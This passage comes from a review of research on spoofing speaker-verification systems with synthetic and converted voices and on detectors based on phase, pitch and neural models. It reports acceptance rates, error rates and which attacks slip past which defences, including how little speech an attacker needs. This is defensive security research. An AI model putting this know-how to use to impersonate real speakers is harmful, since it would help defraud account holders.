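With the threshold at zero, the detector had essentially no effect on how many genuine speakers were accepted. The article reports a drop of 0.1 percentage points for the GMM-UBM system, but this is probably a rounding difference, since one speaker out of 283 is 0.35 points. At the higher threshold, acceptance of synthetic voices fell from 8.8% to 2.5%, but the system also rejected about 3% of genuine speakers.

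The researchers also tried replacing the two-stage system with a single classifier that used the 32 spectral numbers and the 21 phase features together. When trained only on human speech, the GMM-UBM version accepted 88.7% of synthetic voices, slightly more than it had without phase, and the SVM version accepted 56.2%. Training with synthetic voices as additional impostors reduced these rates to 40.6% and 3.5%. The SVM version then did fairly well and did not need a separate synthetic model for each customer, but both versions still accepted more synthetic voices than the two-stage system, which accepted 0%. A separate detector can reject a voice on phase alone, but in a combined score a close spectral match can probably outweigh a poor phase match.

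### The wrong vocoder

All these results came from tests that used STRAIGHT for both the detector's training speech and the attack. In informal tests, the researchers trained the detector on speech from other vocoders but still attacked it with the STRAIGHT voices. Detection fell from 90.1% to 6.3% when the training speech came from a simple vocoder that used pulses and white noise, and to 50% when it came from a vocoder that set phase differently, using group delay modification.

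The detector checks whether a recording fits a model of human speech or a model of synthetic speech better. If the synthetic model contains the phase pattern of only one vocoder, speech from another vocoder may fit the human model better, even though its phases are equally artificial. Accuracy on human speech stayed at 100% in these tests, so a service that tested its detector only on real customers would not notice the problem.

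De Leon and colleagues concluded that the defender must train the detector with the same vocoder the impostor uses. But a defender would rarely know which vocoder that was, and the impostor could change it. De Leon's group suggested adapting the detector's models to different phase patterns but left this for future work. Better synthesis was another threat. Saratxaga and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop the detector, concluded from their listening test that synthesizers should model phase more carefully to sound better. A synthesizer that did this well would also remove much of the evidence the detector relied on.

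### Transcoded speech as training data after 2012

In *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022), Wang and Yamagishi revived transcoding for use beyond the phase detector, with vocoders based on neural networks. They traced the method to three papers from 2013 to 2015, though Yamagishi and De Leon's group had already used it in 2012. It again appealed because it was convenient, as a vocoder could produce training examples directly from human recordings. By comparison, more than ten organisations had spent six months building a standard 2019 collection of synthetic and converted speech.

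Wang and Yamagishi passed 2,580 human recordings through four neural vocoders and used the results to train a detector built on a large pretrained speech model. On recordings of celebrities collected from the internet, its EER was 7.55%, compared with 17.07% for a similarly trained detector that used the standard 2019 collection. But on one 2021 test set, the detector trained on vocoded speech had an EER of 17.9%, against 3.3% for the other detector, which may have benefited from differences in the silences around real and fake speech. Two detectors without the pretrained model performed badly after training on vocoded speech, with EERs near 50% on many tests.

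Detectors still depended on which vocoders they had trained on, though less than before. The best detector handled older signal-processing vocoders fairly well even though it had not trained on them. It did worse against neural vocoders that generate sound one sample at a time, which were also missing from its training data.

More data alone did not solve the problem. In *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure* (2023), Wang and Yamagishi created more than 9,000 hours of vocoded speech. Further training the pretrained speech model on it reduced the EER across all test sets from 11.13% to 10.54%, and combining the old and new versions of that model reduced it to 9.07%. But when they trained the detector itself on this collection instead of a much smaller vocoded set, the EER of one of their best systems rose from 9.98% to 12.26%. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based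 Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) still warns that training with vocoders can bias a detector towards narrow cues, including breaks in phase, and make it less effective against new synthesizers.

### A detector based on pitch patterns

In *Synthetic Speech Discrimination using Pitch Pattern Statistics Derived from Image Analysis* (2012), De Leon, Stewart and Yamagishi used pitch to try to avoid the need for matched voices. They extended a 2005 method by Ogihara and colleagues, who had tested it on only five people.

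For each moment of voiced speech, the software compares the waveform with copies of itself shifted by 2 to 20 milliseconds. A voice at 100 Hz repeats every 10 milliseconds, so it matches well at that shift. The software plots how well the waveform matches at every moment and shift, which gives a picture of the pitch over time. It turns strong matches black and everything else white, then discards very small or irregular patches. For the remaining black regions, it calculates the average position, which reflects the pitch, the average thickness, and the jitter, which is how much the best-matching shift varies within a region.

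The researchers expected these measurements to differ because synthetic speech was often over-articulated and moved from one sound to the next more abruptly than human speech. They fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the three measurements from synthetic speech and set a threshold on how well a new recording fitted it. They trained the detector on 226 synthetic recordings, from the Blizzard Challenge and the freely available synthesizer Festival, and on human speech from the 330 speakers of the NIST 2002 collection. They tested it on speech from 352 people in the Switchboard telephone collection and from 518 other synthetic voices, including those built from WSJ speech. The detector correctly classified 98% of the human speech and 96% of the synthetic speech.

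The researchers trained the detector on one group of synthetic voices and tested it on another. This design was more realistic than that of the phase experiments, and it required no synthetic copies of customers' voices. The researchers judged the result better than the phase detector's, but they compared it with the 88% from 2011, and the two tests used different human speech.

The choice of human speech may also have made the task easier. The NIST 2002 recordings came from mobile phones and the Switchboard recordings from telephone conversations, while the synthetic speech came directly from synthesizers reading set sentences. The detector could therefore have learned partly to separate telephone conversation from clean reading. This is an inference, but the mechanism is plausible. Telephone noise weakens the match between a waveform and its shifted copy, so fewer points pass the fixed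 threshold and the black regions become thinner. The researchers associated thicker regions with synthetic speech, so noise in the human recordings would exaggerate the difference they were looking for. They did not test human and synthetic speech under the same recording conditions.

Later experiments provide some evidence that pitch was useful even without this difference. *Synthetic speech discrimination systems and methods* (De Leon, Spence and colleagues, 2018), a patent filed in 2014 and assigned to the company VoiceCipher, describes a version of the detector that gives more weight to the words that synthesizers pronounce least like people. The human speech came from both Switchboard and the clean TIMIT recordings, and the detector classified 98% of human and synthetic speech correctly.

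Another version in the patent measures how much pitch patterns vary within each phoneme and rejects a voice that varies too little. It needs no synthetic speech for training, only the customers' enrolment recordings. The inventors tested it on 200 British speakers and synthetic voices built from the same collection, and reported 96.5% accuracy for human speech and 96.0% for synthetic speech. In a test of the whole system, the verifier accepted 83 of the 200 synthetic voices, and the detector then caught all 83 without rejecting any real speakers. The inventors do not explain why it rejected no real speakers when its accuracy for human speech was 96.5%. The 200-speaker test used matched recordings, so a telephone connection cannot account for its result. But the method differed too much from the 2012 detector's for the test to show how well that detector would have done under the same conditions.

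## What later tests confirmed and overturned

De Leon's group had attacked two kinds of verifier with one kind of synthesizer, mostly using recordings from a single corpus. Over the next few years, they and other researchers varied the verifier, the recordings and the attack. Synthetic voices still fooled the verifiers, although the acceptance rate varied widely. The detectors did much worse against attacks their designers had not prepared for.

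### A newer verifier

By 2014 the leading verifiers used i-vectors. An i-vector compresses a recording's supervector into a few hundred numbers that describe how the recording differs from average speech. In McClanahan and colleagues' system, a supervector would have 40,960 entries (1,024 bell curves times 40 numbers per slice), while the i-vector had 400. Another statistical model then scores how likely two i-vectors are to come from the same person.

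They tested this verifier on 340 WSJ readers. It accepted every true claim and two of 115,260 false claims by human impostors. It also accepted 78 of the 340 synthetic voices making matched claims, or 22.9%. In 2012, both verifiers had accepted over 81%.

Chance cannot explain the drop, since a 95% interval around the new figure runs from about 18% to 27%. But as well as changing the verifier, McClanahan and colleagues doubled the enrolment speech to about 180 seconds, added 57 speakers, trained the background model on 30,000 recordings from NIST evaluations instead of on the target speakers, and processed the spectral features differently. They did not explain how they set the threshold. Because they did not run the older verifiers under the new conditions, their result does not show how much of the improvement came from i-vectors.

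A later comparison suggests that i-vectors alone offer little protection. *Anti-Spoofing for Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (Wu, De Leon and colleagues, 2016) tested GMM-UBM and i-vector verifiers on the same British speakers, with background models trained on other corpora. The i-vector verifier was about as easy to fool as the GMM-UBM. It accepted between 82% and 99% of synthetic voices, depending on the synthesizer, the speaker's sex and the amount of enrolment speech.

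The 2016 threshold was looser and let through about 1% of human impostors, which may explain some of the gap between the two i-vector results. A difference in thresholds cannot easily explain the drop from 2012 to 2014, because an SVM verifier in 2012 accepted about as few human impostors as McClanahan's but still accepted most synthetic voices. The cause of the low 2014 figure remains unclear.

McClanahan and colleagues also added a pitch detector that worked phoneme by phoneme and needed only enrolment speech for training. One in the VoiceCipher patent shared both features. On its own, McClanahan's detector had an equal error rate of 32%. Adding a check on unvoiced sounds, such as "s" and "t", reduced this to 12% according to the paper's text, or 13.8% according to its error plot.

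Used after the verifier, the detector caught 53 of the 78 synthetic voices the verifier had accepted, but it also rejected 25 of the 340 real speakers. The whole system therefore accepted the other 25 synthetic voices, or 7.35% of the 340 matched claims. The paper's headline false acceptance rate is only 0.023% because it also includes the 115,260 claims by human impostors, nearly all of which the verifier had rejected. The 2012 phase detector had let through a smaller share, but it required knowledge of the attacker's vocoder.

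The original pitch detector held up better when De Leon and Stewart retested it in *Synthetic Speech Detection Based on Selected Word Discriminators*, using human speech from both clean and telephone recordings. It classified 96% of human and 92% of synthetic speech correctly, slightly worse than in 2012. The test voices belonged to new speakers but came from the same two collections of synthetic speech as the training voices, so the retest did not include an unfamiliar synthesizer.

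### Attacks known in advance

In *A new speaker verification spoofing countermeasure based on local binary patterns* (2013), Alegre, Vipperla and colleagues criticised almost all earlier work on detection for assuming that the defender knew what kind of attack to expect. They wrote that in practice "the spoofing attack can never be known", so a detector that succeeded in the laboratory might still fail against a real attack.

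Their example was a form of voice conversion, which starts with the impostor's own speech. For each short slice of sound, the software computes

Y′(f) = (|Hₓ(f)| / |Hᵧ(f)|) × Y(f)

where Y(f) is the impostor's speech at frequency f, and Hₓ and Hᵧ are filters that describe the vocal tracts of the target and the impostor. The ratio is a positive number, so it makes each frequency stronger or weaker without changing its phase. If a component has strength 2 and phase 0.5 radians and the ratio is 1.5, the result has strength 3 and phase 0.5. Relative phase shift depends only on phases, so a phase detector would find roughly the values it expects from a human. The pitch is also human, which leaves a pitch detector little to find.

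De Leon and colleagues suggested in 2012 that their phase detector would also catch converted voices. That is plausible when the conversion software rebuilds the speech with a vocoder, but not when it keeps the impostor's natural phases. Other researchers have since designed attacks to get past phase detectors, including the one in *Postprocessing synthetic speech with a complex cepstrum vocoder*.

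Alegre and colleagues also independently tested the original attack. They used recordings of men from a 2006 NIST evaluation, mostly telephone speech, and a synthesizer whose average voice came from a separate corpus. This removed two of the advantages the attacker had in the WSJ design. With thresholds that rejected 10% of true claims, a GMM-UBM verifier accepted 82% of synthetic voices, close to the 2012 figure. The plain SVM verifier accepted only 35%, and three more elaborate verifiers accepted between 20% and 62%. The attack therefore worked outside clean newspaper recordings, but GMM-UBM and SVM no longer gave similar results, as they had in 2012.

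Alegre and colleagues built a detector that treats the changing spectrum as an image and analyses its texture. Its EER was 0.5% for synthetic speech and 8% for converted speech, compared with 10% and 2.7% for the same laboratory's previous detector. They acknowledged that they too had designed their detector with a particular attack in mind, and asked for formal evaluations in which designers would not know the attacks.

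De Leon and Yamagishi later agreed, in a review written with Evans and colleagues, that no general method existed for detecting synthetic speech regardless of how it was made. In their 2016 paper with Wu, they criticized earlier studies for the same lack of generality, since most had covered only one type of attack.

### Unfamiliar vocoders and the 2015 challenge

*A cross-vocoder study of speaker independent synthetic speech detection using phase information* (Sanchez, Saratxaga and colleagues, 2014) addressed two weaknesses of the original phase detector, which co-authors Saratxaga and Hernaez had helped develop. The researchers replaced the separate models for each customer with one model of human speech and one of synthetic speech. This worked very well for every vocoder they tried, so a service did not need to prepare a detector for each new customer.

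In *Use of the harmonic phase in synthetic speech detection*, Sanchez (2016) reported that a detector trained on one vocoder generally failed on others, which confirmed the informal result of 2012. Training on several vocoders together improved detection of speech from vocoders left out of the training data when the detector used phase features, but not when it used MFCCs.

ASVspoof 2015, a public competition whose evaluation plan Yamagishi co-wrote, was a harder test. The organisers gave teams examples of five attacks, three using voice conversion and two using speech synthesis. They then tested the detectors on new examples of these and on five unknown attacks. Sanchez, Saratxaga and colleagues entered four versions of a phase detector, described in *The AHOLAB RPS SSD Spoofing Challenge 2015 submission*. The table gives their EERs in per cent.

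| Speech used to train the detector | Known attacks | Unknown attacks | All attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge training set | 0.21 | 8.88 | 4.55 |
| Challenge training and development sets | 0.15 | 8.92 | 4.54 |
| WSJ speech transcoded with three vocoders | 9.85 | 17.37 | 13.61 |
| Challenge training set and transcoded WSJ speech | 2.04 | 11.29 | 6.67 |

Four of the unknown attacks used voice conversion with the STRAIGHT vocoder. The fifth was MaryTTS, a unit-selection synthesizer that does not use a vocoder, and the team blamed it for much of the increase in errors. They gave no separate figure for it, but if the unknown-attack score is the average of five EERs, an EER of about 44% on MaryTTS, close to guessing, would be enough to produce the whole 8.88%.

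The detector trained only on transcoded WSJ speech had an EER of nearly 10% on the other set of attacks. Those attacks all used vocoders, so MaryTTS cannot be the reason. The team found that this detector gave the challenge's human speech unexpectedly low scores, and suspected that different recording conditions had altered the speech's phases. A phase detector might then misclassify human speech from an unfamiliar recording set-up as vocoded. The 2012 experiments could not have revealed this problem, because both their training and test speech came from the WSJ corpus.

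The phase detector finished eleventh of 16 entries, but all 16 did worse on unknown attacks than on known ones. The winner's EER rose from 0.41% to 2.01%. After tests on the challenge data and other synthesizers, Wu (2016) concluded more favourably in *Synthetic speech detection using phase information* that phase could be used successfully even against unknown attacks. The two assessments are compatible if the unknown attack uses a vocoder with artificial phases. Sanchez acknowledged that vocoders that keep the original phases, and synthesizers without a vocoder, remained a threat.

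### Thirteen attacks on the same speakers

The 2016 study by Wu and colleagues examined attacks and defences together. They took studio-quality recordings of 106 British speakers and built five synthesis and eight conversion systems. They tested six detectors and three types of verifier, with each verifier enrolled on either five or 50 short sentences per customer. The detectors' training data included five of the attacks but not the other eight.

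The table shows results for five of the attacks, in per cent. The verifier is the i-vector system enrolled with 50 sentences. "Missed" means a detector or listener classed the speech as human.

| Attack | Accepted by verifier, men / women | Missed by MFCC detector | Missed by phase detector | Missed by pitch detector | Missed by combined detector | Missed by listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
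| HMM synthesis, about 40 sentences | 97.8 / 96.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Unit selection (MaryTTS) | 98.7 / 98.1 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 2.0 | 97.8 | 8.1 |
| Conversion with the Festvox toolkit | 99.5 / 93.5 | 0.8 | 21.9 | 60.6 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Conversion by kernel regression | 89.3 / 86.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Conversion of spectral slope only | 1.7 / 3.6 | 27.1 | 0.4 | 68.7 | 0.8 | 23.8 |

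These results showed how much speech an attacker needs, which the WSJ experiments had left open. An HMM synthesizer adapted with 24 sentences, or roughly 50 seconds of speech, fooled different verifiers between 76% and 95% of the time. Using about 40 sentences raised the success rate by some four percentage points. Giving the verifier more speech made it better at rejecting human impostors but generally did not help against synthetic imitations. The attacker still had the advantage that the attack and enrolment recordings came from the same studio.

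The study also overturned De Leon and colleagues' assumption that unit selection needed too much speech to be useful to impostors. A voice can fool a verifier even if it would be poor for reading books aloud. Wu and colleagues gave their synthesizers no more than 44 short sentences per target, about a minute and a half, and verifiers accepted 87% to 99% of the MaryTTS speech.

MaryTTS also got past most detectors. It uses pieces of real waveforms, which keep their natural phases and spectral detail. Only the pitch detector, a version of the one De Leon, Stewart and Yamagishi had introduced in 2012, caught it reliably. But that detector missed most speech from several conversion systems, which copied their pitch movements from a human speaker.

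Wu and colleagues weighted the detectors in their combined system using the five known attacks. The pitch detector did badly on two of those, so it received a weight of 0.97, compared with 26.71 for the MFCC detector. The combined system missed 97.8% of MaryTTS speech but less than 1% of speech from each of the other attacks. Knowledge of some attacks had led the designers to discount the one method that worked against another, a clear example of the problem Alegre and colleagues had described.

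The phase detector in this study used a different measure from relative phase shift. It caught nearly all speech from six of the eight conversion systems but missed about a fifth of the speech from the other two, so the 2012 suggestion about converted voices was right for many vocoder-based methods. The MFCC detector did about as well overall, so ordinary spectral features can reveal synthetic speech when a detector is trained on examples of it. The early verifiers used similar features but were trained only to tell people apart.

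### How people compared with machines

Wu and colleagues also recruited 100 native English speakers and asked them to imagine guarding access to bank accounts. After hearing five sentences from the account holder, listeners accepted 2.4% of human impostors and rejected 9.4% of genuine speakers. The i-vector verifier with five enrolment sentences accepted about 1.5% of impostors.

In another task, listeners decided whether artificial voices resembled the account holder, while trying to ignore poor sound quality. They accepted only 32% to 39% of the HMM voices, compared with 76% of the MaryTTS voices. Verifiers therefore accepted HMM voices much more often than people did. This fits the earlier explanation that verifiers measure only a narrow part of what people hear.

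In the detection task, 84 listeners classified recordings as human or artificial. They mistook 5% to 8% of HMM speech for human and 12% of human speech for artificial. The informal listening result that De Leon and colleagues reported in 2011 was therefore broadly right but somewhat too strong. The automatic detectors missed fewer examples of most attacks than the listeners did, but the listeners missed only 8% of MaryTTS speech, far less than nearly all the detectors. The researchers suggested that call centres combine human and automatic decisions.

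### Neural vocoders and training data

Modern voice cloning usually uses neural networks, including neural vocoders. In *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors performed on unfamiliar generators and recordings. They assembled more than 3,000 hours of speech, including human recordings rebuilt with 12 vocoders. Their detectors used a model pretrained on 437,000 hours of speech in 128 languages.

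Such broad pretraining did not remove the old weakness. A detector trained on speech from the vocoder HiFi-GAN had an average EER of 9.1%, but one trained on WaveGlow speech averaged 32.4%. The HiFi-GAN detector's EER also varied with recording conditions, from 1.2% on a Japanese collection to 17.2% on YouTube recordings, although both tests used the same 12 vocoders. Garg and colleagues tested only detectors, so these figures do not show how often a current verifier would accept a cloned voice.

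Training on more vocoders did not necessarily help. Detectors trained on several vocoders had average EERs of about 14% to 15%, worse than the one trained only on HiFi-GAN. This conflicts with Sanchez's result for phase features but resembles the 2015 challenge entry, where adding transcoded speech increased the errors. On the celebrity recordings that Wang and Yamagishi had also used, a combination of five HiFi-GAN detectors, each trained on only four speakers, reached an EER of 5.7%, compared with 6.1% for the best earlier result, from Wang and Yamagishi's much larger vocoded collection.

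All these detectors trained on transcoded speech, which is human recordings rebuilt by a vocoder, as De Leon's group had done in 2012. This method also keeps a detector from using the length of silences to tell a recording from its rebuilt copy. Wang and Yamagishi found that further training the vocoder on the recordings it would rebuild cut a detector's EER across their test sets from 40.0% to 16.4%. They improved on this by training the detector on each human recording alongside its rebuilt copies, with a training rule that pushed the two classes apart.

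The 2012 article rarely receives credit for the idea. De Leon and Stewart explicitly trace the idea to that article, but De Leon co-wrote it. Garg and colleagues credit the 2014 study by Sanchez and colleagues and later work by Wang and Yamagishi. Sanchez called the technique novel in 2016, even though the thesis summary lists the 2012 article among its references.
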